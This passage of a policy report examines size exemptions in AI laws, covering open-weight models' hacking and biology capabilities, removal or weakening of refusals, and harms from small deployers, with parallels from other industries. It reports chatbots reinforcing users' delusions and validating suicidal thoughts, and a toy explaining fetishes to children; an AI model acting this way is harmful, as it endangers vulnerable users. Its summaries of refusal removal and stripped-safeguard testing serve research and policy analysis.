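| Distillation, at the ten-fold saving | 10^25 | $14 million |
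| 100 to 1,000 times more computing per request | 10^24 | $1.4 million |

I would not read the lower rows as price quotes.

They are best cases from studies up to 2024, and they leave out the cost of generating a larger model's outputs. Many newer models also already use a lot of computing for each answer, so there may be less left to gain.

Run-time computing makes every answer more expensive, but that is a small obstacle for an attacker who needs only one exploit. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, got working Firefox exploits from GLM-5.3 at roughly $1,000 each. The expense matters more for an app with a million users, and it is why Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that developers will rely heavily on run-time computing. More computing doesn't always help, either. On AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step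 11 and then stalled.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the EU's compute threshold does not appear to count run-time computing, so a firm that builds a wrapper can gain this extra ability without getting closer to the threshold.

### Worst-case tests before release

In August 2025 OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competition problems. Both versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below "High", the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards.

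This is useful evidence about small developers because OpenAI used training tools and expertise that few of them could match. If OpenAI couldn't get gpt-oss to a dangerous level in 2025, a twelve-person company probably couldn't have either.

It is much weaker evidence about later models. In Edwards and Emberson's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 of April 2026 scores 152 on the general index, against 147 for o3 and 141 for gpt-oss. The uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and o3 overlap, and the index doesn't measure biology or hacking specifically. Even so, an open model had probably caught up within eight months with o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison, even without fine-tuning for harm.

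OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. That is a reasonable argument for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass.

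Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's researchers nevertheless concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards against misuse. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

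Stronger refusals would have given only limited protection, because people who have a model's weights can deliberately remove its refusals. A test like OpenAI's, which measures what a model can do after someone has tried to make it more harmful, is therefore more informative for an open-weight release.

### How well-meant fine-tuning weakens refusals

A firm can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Researchers usually study this by fine-tuning a model on harmless data and comparing how many harmful requests it answers before and after.

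*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models, each with 7 billion parameters, on maths problems, short texts labelled by sentiment, and computer code. Both models answered more harmful requests afterwards, and the effect was larger when the data also contained some harmful examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier studies in which harmless general-purpose data had a similar effect. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites research that found the problem in models adapted for medicine, finance and law.

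One explanation is that safety training is shallow. It mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so the model learns to begin with a refusal but keeps the knowledge it would need to answer. A little training on something unrelated can then disrupt the refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* also tests training methods meant to preserve refusals, which a careful company could use.

The Llama 2 and Mistral models are old and small, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. Weaker refusals also matter only if the model was already refusing dangerous requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, so accidentally weakening its refusals would have changed little on those tasks. It could have changed more in biology, where the model answered sensitive questions more often than US models but less often than other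 Chinese models.

### Fine-tuning on the lab's servers or on the firm's own

A lab that offers fine-tuning on its own service can filter openly harmful examples out of the training data, but the filters tend to miss harmless-looking examples that make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). The lab would therefore also have to test the fine-tuned model.

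The lab's outer filters, which check inputs and outputs, can make up for a model's weak refusals. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes testing an early version of OpenAI's model with these filters switched off. The model rarely refused one set of biology requests that it should have turned down, while versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. Nobody had fine-tuned the model to cause this, but a customer's fine-tuning could weaken refusals in a similar way, and the outer filters could again make up for it.

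A firm that downloads the weights has no such second layer unless it builds one. Its wait for today's best capabilities without a lab's filters therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open models will match the cyber skills of November 2026's GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will reproduce the big jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

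### What novices managed in a real laboratory

Biology is harder to judge, since a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped people with little or no laboratory experience do such work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 participants worked alone on tasks that mimic the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

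Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. Only nine people succeeded in total, so the AI group's true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the other group's to 2.6 times as high.

Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (69% against 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, but this is also compatible with no benefit.

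Participants had access to the model with its filters off, roughly what a careless small firm might have offered its users in 2025. That access made no large, reliable difference for novices at the time. The trial didn't include trained biologists, who might have used the same advice better.

The result is also less reassuring about newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined participants' conversations and notebooks from a task in which people had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that clumsy lab work was the main problem.

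According to the notebooks, only 29 people had a workable plan in their last attempt, meaning they used the right pieces and the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Many of the failures came from bad plans, and the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Better advice wouldn't have been enough for everyone, since 17 people with a workable plan still failed, but a repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect.

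How soon such help reaches open models is less clear than for hacking, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. CAISI's general science tests suggest the gap may be small. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, against 93% for Mythos Preview, and 75% against 83% on a harder set. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) informally compared several models by having an expert grade their answers to one legitimate research question. Two open models scored 85% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, while the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question can't establish a lag, and none of these tests shows whether a novice could follow the advice in a laboratory.

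## Harms recorded from small deployers

Thousands of language models with their refusal training removed are free to download, and most of the people who share them seem to work alone or in small teams. Researchers have counted these models but know much less about how people use them. The evidence of harm comes mostly from individual cases, such as a talking teddy bear, websites that undress people in photographs, and companion chatbots.

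### Language models with the refusals removed

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". By September 2025 the search had found 8,608 of them, from 1,303 accounts. Sokhansanj then put 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and crime, to 20 of these modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19%.

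Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 repackaged copies published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. About 89 originals were published a month until a tool that automates the work appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month after that. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used machine learning to find about 11,000 such models.

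All these numbers are rough. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which would also catch models for interactive fiction that still refuse dangerous requests. Garcia and colleagues had GPT-5 sort their search results and did not measure how often it was wrong.

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, because someone who downloads the same model five times is counted five times. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the modified models, but a single ordinary model from Alibaba's Qwen family had 38.4 million.

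A few accounts are responsible for most of the distribution. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts supplied 61% of the downloads, and in the later count three accounts made 52% of the copies. Hugging Face could therefore slow the spread by acting against a few accounts, but it could not reverse the spread. One of those three accounts has since disappeared from the site along with its 936 copies, but Garcia and colleagues report that further copies remain elsewhere.

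Size exemptions explain almost none of these harms. Removing a model's refusals takes far too little compute to trigger the EU's model duties, whether a hobbyist or a multinational does it, and probably too little to trigger the US frontier laws.

### Apps built on these models

Garcia and colleagues also searched the software-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 apps that use or recommend a model without refusals. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad ends. More than a third of the apps were general chatbots.

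Few of these apps seem to be popular. Together they had about 11,600 GitHub stars, or roughly seven each, which users give to projects they like. Many are probably personal projects rather than products, and the number of apps does not measure the number of victims, so it is better evidence of intent than of harm.

Venice.ai, a commercial example, sells access to 144 models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, and also offers models without refusals. For one of these, it commissioned a modified version of an open-weight model made by the French company Mistral. The modified version reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Other people then made 73 copies of it.

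Anthropic's filters still apply if Venice.ai sends requests for Claude to Anthropic's servers, but Mistral has no such control over the modified version of its model. Venice.ai's size doesn't affect its duties under the EU's compute rule. Companies like this seem to have been rare in 2025. Sokhansanj found only one model of this kind among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models.

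### Deepfake models of real people

People also share models that produce pictures of a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

In a separate sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, researchers checked names and descriptions by hand and found about 2,100 models of real people, 96% of them women. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

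Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they inferred how people use the models. Uploaders had tagged about 5,000 of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", and some descriptions mentioned training on pornography. Other uploaders may have hidden their models' purpose to stay within the site's rules.

The makers look like hobbyists. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of those accounts had uploaded only one of the models, and one account had uploaded 975. Users tipped roughly $1,500 for all the models together, or about 50 cents per account, though some makers may have earned money elsewhere.

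Both sites had rules that could have stopped much of this. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people in it, yet it hosted almost 200 of the deepfake models in the sample. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them. Civitai could also remove models when it tried, and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material.

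### The FoloToy teddy bear

Kumma is a talking teddy bear from FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore. It is a wrapper around other companies' models. U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested it for *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), its annual report on unsafe toys.

Landymore reports the group's findings in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. With its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the bear explained sexual fetishes in detail to a user it should have assumed was a child. With a Mistral model, it gave advice on where to find knives and pills and how to light matches.

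OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025 for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Futurism reported that FoloToy said it had stopped selling all its toys and was checking their safety. But its bear soon ran on another model. AFP found on FoloToy's website that the bear now used Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

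FoloToy put the toys back on sale before the end of the month, after what it called a full week of review. Customers could again choose OpenAI models on its website, this time two versions of the newer GPT-5.1. Neither company told Landymore whether OpenAI had formally restored access.

OpenAI's suspension probably did some good, since FoloToy says it strengthened its filters and it stopped relying on GPT-4o. But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had bought the toy and published the results, and FoloToy found a replacement model within days.

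FoloToy's small size did not exempt it from any duty. The consumer group complained that AI toys were "still practically unregulated", and the complaint applied equally to Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers, which had a partnership with OpenAI. The few existing rules, such as the US law on children's online privacy, addressed a different problem.

The case also shows a limit to upstream safeguards. GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, and an adult who asks how to light a match should get an answer. Somebody who knew that the user was a child had to set stricter limits. A law could put that duty on whoever sells the toy, but if it exempted small toymakers, it would not cover firms like FoloToy.

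### What developers know about their small customers

The same consumer group later tested how carefully AI developers check new customers. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked the testers no substantive questions and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes each time. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that they also found more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's models.

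A developer may not know that a company is using its model. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI, asked about another toymaker, Alilo, said it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no requests from its web domain. OpenAI was still investigating whether Alilo was using its models. A toymaker could do so without dealing with OpenAI directly by buying access through a reseller.

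A developer's ignorance of who is using its model matters less for dangerous capabilities than for toys. The developer can refuse to help anyone with a biological weapon, so it doesn't need to know which product a request came from. But it has to know something about the user to decide whether a conversation about sex is acceptable. The weak checks on FoloToy are therefore poor evidence that a small company using the same model could get weapons advice through the developer's filters.

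### Nudification sites and the EU's ban

The EU's ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced. That morning, Mantzarlis and Shultz checked the ten most-visited nudification sites and could still open nine of them from Germany and Italy (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). In October the sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU, about a sixth of their worldwide total.

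A test of ten sites used a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the person without requiring payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent.

The ban protects only identifiable people, but the test does not show what the sites would do with a photograph of a real person. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators should either see how the sites process pictures or be able to legally test the sites with photographs donated by volunteers.

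A website with millions of visits can have three employees, so traffic doesn't show how big the companies behind these sites are. But it suggests that a size test based on staff would be unsuitable.

The model's original developer can do little about some of these sites. At least two send users' photographs to a model they label as Qwen. If the label is right and the sites run an open-weight version themselves, Alibaba, Qwen's developer, cannot cut them off. Other companies have more influence. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the sites depend on mainstream firms such as Google and Cloudflare, and that Meta was carrying advertisements for the platform behind one of them.

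According to the recitals of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended for making such images. It also breaks the ban if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. What counts as reasonable depends on the system and how the provider distributes it, so a small firm with a powerful image generator cannot use its small staff alone as an excuse.

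Until December 2026, the AI Act had no explicit ban of this kind for companies of any size. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include one. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament each added one in 2026. The earlier harm was therefore possible because the law had a gap, not because it exempted small firms.

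A small operator might treat the Act's lower maximum fines as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw the system would hurt the operator more, but there has to be an authority to issue it. On the first day of the ban, Austria's Green party complained in a press release that Austria had not yet named one (Grüne, 2026). Because the complaint dates from the first day, it is weak evidence of how well the ban will work in a year's time.

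The ban also misses some of the people who make these images. The Act's rules for deployers cover only professional use, so they do not apply to a teenager at home who turns a classmate's photograph into a fake nude, though criminal law often does. A hobbyist who uploads a deepfake model for free may not be covered either, because the Act's rules on supplying a system apply only to commercial activity.

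### Character.AI and what "small" means

Character.AI is a companion service on which users talk to invented characters. Former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and investors once valued it at over $1 billion. From 2024, parents sued the company, alleging that conversations with its chatbots contributed to their children's suicides and other harm. In late 2025, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

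Whether this company was small depends on the measure a law uses. It had well under 250 employees, so it could have been an SME under the EU's definition if its turnover was low enough. Its revenue was far below the $500 million threshold in the US frontier laws. But it had millions of users, far more than the 100,000 consumers at which California's privacy law applies. An exemption for companion apps based on staff or revenue might have covered one of the most popular.

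No size exemption caused the harm the parents alleged. When the first of them sued, US states had not yet passed the companion-chatbot laws described earlier, so a company with 50,000 staff would have been just as free to offer the same service. Character.AI had also trained its own models, so there was no upstream developer to cut it off.

### Similar failures at large companies

OpenAI has had similar trouble with ChatGPT. Landymore mentions several lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o led to the deaths of users who had become obsessed with it, after long conversations in which it reinforced their delusions and validated their suicidal thoughts. OpenAI had far more money and safety staff than Character.AI at the time.

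Nudified images also come from major platforms. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of large numbers of real women so that they appeared undressed. Regulators in Europe opened investigations. X made this possible for people who would never have looked for a nudification site.

These examples make it hard to blame the harms on small company size in general. But they do not show that large and small companies are equally careless, because a large company's failures affect more people and attract more reporters. Large companies may also be easier to correct, since a regulator knows where to find xAI, while a nudification site can reopen under another name.

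### Incident databases do not record firm size

An incident database could in principle show whether small or large firms cause more harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which is public and lists the companies alleged to have developed and deployed each system. The OECD runs another that gathers incidents from the news. Neither seems to sort its entries by company size.

A researcher could look up each company's size, but would then have to choose what to compare the incidents with. Suppose a database contained 100 incidents with chatbot apps, 70 at small firms and 30 at large ones, and that small firms ran 95% of the apps but had only 5% of the users.

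| Comparison | Small firms | Large firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 1% of users | 70 ÷ 5 = 14 | 30 ÷ 95 = 0.32 | Small firms are about 44 times worse |
| Incidents per 1% of apps | 70 ÷ 95 = 0.74 | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | Large firms are about 8 times worse |

The first comparison is more useful to a parent choosing an app, while the second is closer to what a regulator needs to decide whether one more small firm is worth inspecting.

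Even the right comparison would not show the effect of an exemption, since small firms differ from large ones in many other ways. Comparing firms just above and just below a legal threshold would be more informative. Colorado's exemption for small deployers could have allowed such a comparison, but it never took effect. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which start in January 2027, may provide the first good opportunity in the US, though only for unfair decisions about people.

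Reporting also favors harms that people notice. A consumer group can buy a toy and test it in an afternoon, and a woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself knows that something has happened. A company that has been hacked usually can't tell whether the attacker had help from a model, let alone which one. WYSU (2026) reports that use of open-weight models is especially hard to observe because they can run without an internet connection. This helps explain why the recorded harms are mainly sexual images and harm to children.

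### The search for a catastrophic case

There seems to be no public record of a firm exempt because of its size passing on a dangerous capability that then led to a catastrophe. The closest report is WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, which says that somebody in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building. The report does not mention any attack being carried out or say whether the model's answers were correct. No exempt firm is known to have been involved, and the person may have downloaded the model directly.

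In April 2026, NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, demonstrated models that do not refuse requests to members of the House of Representatives. Representative Andy Ogles said he was frightened by how readily available the models were. Their availability is well documented in the counts on Hugging Face. But Sokhansanj's test measured only whether models complied, and a model that agrees to help with a weapon may still give bad advice.

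Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the open-weight model from the previous section that can build working browser attacks, is a stronger example of the capability itself becoming publicly available. Z.ai counts as small by revenue under the US state laws, but its size may not be what exempts it from their heavier duties, because its models may well fall below the compute threshold anyway.

Until GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, small firms could not download a model as good at hacking. The lack of a recorded disaster before then is therefore weak evidence that exempting small firms is safe now.

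## What size thresholds did in other industries

Size thresholds in AI laws are too new for anyone to compare how companies behaved before and after they took effect. Economists have made such comparisons for older laws, including French employment rules, US accounting rules and US laws on oil spills.

These studies measure three different effects. A firm may stay small to avoid a rule, which can reduce employment and investment but does not by itself endanger anyone. Risky work may move from large firms to small ones. Total harm may also rise, but neither of the first two effects necessarily causes this. If small firms are as careful as large ones, work can move to them without causing more accidents.

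### French firms with 49 employees

Many French employment duties used to begin at 50 employees. A firm that reached that size had to set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan, and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of the firm's payroll.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers. Far more manufacturers reported 49 employees than 50. Firms also seemed to get stuck at 49. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

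Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the duties from the distribution of firm sizes. The number of firms normally falls in a regular way as size increases, following a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France the line dropped at around 50 employees and then continued at a lower level with the same slope. They calculated from that drop that the duties had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour at firms above the threshold. They also estimated that hiring a 50th employee brought extra costs of about a fifth of one average wage.

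Garicano and colleagues put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost. These figures depend heavily on the model. In a 2013 version, they had estimated a loss of less than 1% with flexible wages and more than 5% without them. The figures also leave out any benefits, such as accidents the health and safety committees may have prevented.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) later questioned whether firms were really staying small. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, they compared the tax records with payroll records. Employers write their own staff numbers on the tax return and face no tax penalty for a wrong number. Payroll records list every employee, and errors can lead to heavy fines. When the researchers recounted each firm's staff from the payroll records, the spike at 49 disappeared.

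Many firms that had passed 50 employees reported fewer. The share of firms that under-reported rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, and those with 51 tended to leave out two.

Under-reporting seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the reported number of employees passed 49, but hardly changed when the real number reached 50. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that unions and employees relied on the reported number because it was usually the only one they could look up. Firms that under-reported went on to grow about as fast as others of the same real size.

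Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it was a major factor, since employers who lied risked fines and prison. They also got similar cost estimates from payroll data, because those estimates depend more on the drop in the whole line than on the spike. This is a reasonable defence of the 2.3% figure, though many firms above the threshold were not obeying the rules whose cost it is meant to measure. It gives less support to the claim that firms stopped hiring at 49, and the payroll evidence is stronger on that point.

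The same doubt affects research on innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied more than 150,000 French firms and found that the threshold held back patenting at firms just below it, according to a summary by ITIF (2021), a US technology think tank. If so, a size threshold in an AI law might discourage research as well as hiring. But Askenazy and colleagues list this study among those that generally relied on the staff numbers firms reported.

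### US companies below $75 million

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US accounting rules. Its Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls (the procedures that keep its accounts accurate) and an outside auditor to check that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed these duties for companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) below $75 million. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's check, according to *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?*.

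*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) tested whether companies deliberately stayed below the $75 million threshold. It compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones that already had to comply. The larger companies had little reason to shrink below $75 million, because once a company crossed the threshold, it could leave the stricter category only if its revenue and float were both below $25 million for two years in a row.

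The sample contained 6,946 observations, each covering one company in one year. The researchers measured the gap between the two groups in 1999–2001, before the Act, and again in 2003–2005, after the first postponement. They estimated from the change in that gap that the exemption made a company about 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below $75 million a year later. Across the whole sample, the probability of being below that threshold a year later was 77%.

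Exempt companies invested less than the comparison group, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also seem to have timed their announcements around the SEC's test, which used the float on one day a year, the last business day of the second fiscal quarter. In that quarter, exempt companies published more bad news and reported lower earnings.

This is better evidence that firms stayed small than the French spike is, because lower investment is a real change in a business. But the comparison is imperfect because the exempt companies were smaller. Their median sales after the Act were about $40 million, half the median of the other group, and stock markets may have treated the two groups differently for other reasons. Gao and colleagues adjusted for market and industry returns, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

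They could not tell whether managers were protecting shareholders from a costly rule or themselves from scrutiny, and they did not measure whether exempt companies committed more fraud. They say their results do not settle whether such exemptions benefit society.

### Hazardous work in small companies

A factory worker who breathes in a dangerous chemical may not fall ill for twenty years. By then, a small employer may have closed or have too little money to pay damages. A large company could therefore save money by leaving the dangerous work to a small contractor.

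Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of liability evasion in the rate at which new small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980. Their book chapter of the same name links changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in the number of small corporations entering risky industries. They estimated that the incentive to evade liability had led to "roughly a 20 percent increase" in the number of small US corporations, according to a passage quoted in Brooks (2002), *Liability and Organizational Choice*.

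That is a very large effect to attribute to one cause. Small firms can multiply in an industry for many reasons, including new technology and cheaper contractors, and a count of new firms does not show which of them took over work from a large company or how many workers fell ill. The study supports the idea that risky work moves to small firms, but the 20% figure warrants more caution.

Brooks also cites research by James Rebitzer on the petrochemical industry, where large companies often hired contractors to train and supervise some workers, even though they were often better placed to do it themselves. Employers' liability for those workers encouraged the practice.

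### Oil shipping after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the liability of ship owners and operators and let states set their own rules. Most coastal states put no upper limit on liability. Tanker owners and others warned that large oil companies would stop carrying oil in US waters and leave the work to small companies with old ships and little money.

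The opposite seems to have happened. Brooks used US Army Corps of Engineers records to calculate the share of crude oil shipped by water within the US that travelled on vessels operated by about 20 of the largest oil companies. That share had been between 27% and 29% since 1982. It rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990, and was 66.7% in 1996.

Britain, which had no similar change in its law, served as a comparison. Large oil companies' domestic tanker shipments there rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year. In the US, they rose by 114% in 1990 and stayed far above their earlier level.

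The speed of the US change is a little suspicious. The share more than doubled during 1990, although the Act became law only in August. Companies may have acted early because the spill had shown them what an accident could cost. But a change in how companies recorded their voyages could also produce such a jump, and Brooks's checks on the figures used the same shipping records.

Ship ownership data from other agencies show a slower change in the same direction. The large companies owned 31% of the US tanker fleet's capacity in both 1989 and 1991, and 42% in 1996. Their fleets shrank over this period, but independent owners' fleets shrank faster.

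Brooks explains the shift with a numerical example. An oil company can carry its own cargo or hire a contractor with assets of 500. A successful voyage is worth 100. An accident makes the voyage worth nothing and causes damage of 1,000. Careful sailing costs 10 and has a 1% risk of an accident, while careless sailing costs 2 and has a 2% risk.

- If the oil company sails carefully itself, its expected profit is 99 − 10 − 10 = 79.
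- If the contractor sails carelessly, the two firms' combined expected profit is 98 − 2 − 10 = 86, because the contractor can pay only about half of the damage.

Hiring the contractor therefore gains them 7, at the expense of anyone whose losses go unpaid. The gain shrinks if a court might make the oil company pay the rest. The table applies Brooks's numbers to different chances of this.

| Chance that the oil company pays the rest | Gain from hiring the contractor, damage of 1,000 | Gain from hiring the contractor, damage of 2,000 |
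|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 17 |
| 10% | 6 | 14 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 1 | −1 |

Brooks concludes that oil companies contract out less as liability increases, whenever they have some chance of paying for the contractor's accident. His numbers support this only if that chance is above one half. If it is 10%, doubling the damage more than doubles the gain from hiring the contractor.

His explanation therefore works best if oil companies thought they would probably suffer for a contractor's spill, in court or through their reputations. Some states gave them grounds to think so by making cargo owners liable as well as shipowners, and companies that kept using contractors set up costly inspections of the contractors' vessels.

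However, many of the large companies responded to the extra risk by moving their US shipping into subsidiaries, often with names unlike the parent's. Exxon's shipping business became Sea-River, though Exxon denied that it was trying to avoid liability. Brooks counts subsidiaries as part of the large companies, so his figures could show more oil on their ships even if the parents were risking less of their own money.

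### Did total harm rise?

Of these studies, only Brooks's reports a direct measure of harm to outsiders. Tankers and barges had 704 spills in 1989 and 435 in 1996. They spilled about 2 million to 7 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1988, and less than 1.4 million a year from 1991 to 1996.

Harm fell as large companies took over more of the shipping, but that does not prove they were safer than small ones. The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls, oil companies inspected hired ships more closely, and ships carried less domestic crude. The number of spills had already fallen by almost half between 1980 and 1989.

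Even when work does move to less careful firms, a law can still reduce total harm. Suppose large firms do 1,000 hazardous jobs a year, and 2% of the jobs end in an accident. A new rule halves that rate, but 200 of the jobs move to exempt small firms, where the rate is 3%:

- Before the rule: 1,000 × 2% = 20 accidents
- After the rule, if no jobs move: 1,000 × 1% = 10 accidents
- After the rule, if 200 jobs move: 800 × 1% + 200 × 3% = 14 accidents

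The exemption reduces the rule's benefit by 40%, but the rule still prevents six accidents a year. Half the jobs would have to move before the benefit disappeared. Someone who counted only the jobs that moved might wrongly conclude that the rule had backfired.

### Would AI companies stay small?

An AI company is unlikely to hold its revenue below $500 million for long just to avoid the heavier duties in the US state laws. The companies that Gao and colleagues studied were much smaller, so the fixed cost of compliance took a larger share of their income. To stay under the threshold, a lab with $480 million in revenue would have to turn away customers, who would go to its competitors.

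Timing is a more realistic concern. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a lab close to the threshold could stay exempt for another year by moving a few large sales from December to January. The exempt US companies did something similar with bad news before the SEC's test date. A law could make this harder by averaging revenue over several years, as the federal FRONTIER Act in effect does by using a 36-month total.

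Staying below a compute threshold would be easier. A developer that planned to use 10^26 FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and lose only 1% of its planned compute. By the formula that Pistillo and Villalobos use, this would raise the model's prediction error by about 0.15%, far too little to notice. We should therefore expect some models to end up just below the threshold, as French firms did on their tax returns. A developer that wants a model several times larger cannot do this, so the threshold would still cover the biggest training runs.

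Developers might also misreport their compute, but only by a modest amount. At the round chip speed used in earlier sections, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly 32,000 chips running for three months. The data centre's owner and the electricity supplier would notice a project of that size, but they would find it much harder to tell whether its total compute was slightly above or below the threshold.

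Askenazy and colleagues recommend that French authorities check firms' size against reliable records instead of trusting what firms declare. An AI regulator could similarly check a developer's figures against its computing and electricity bills.

### Would risky AI work move to small firms?

The studies of hazardous work are a poor guide to what large labs will do with their best models. An oil company that hires a tanker hands over only the job of shipping its oil. To escape the affiliate rules, a lab would have to give up control of a valuable model, perhaps to a future competitor.

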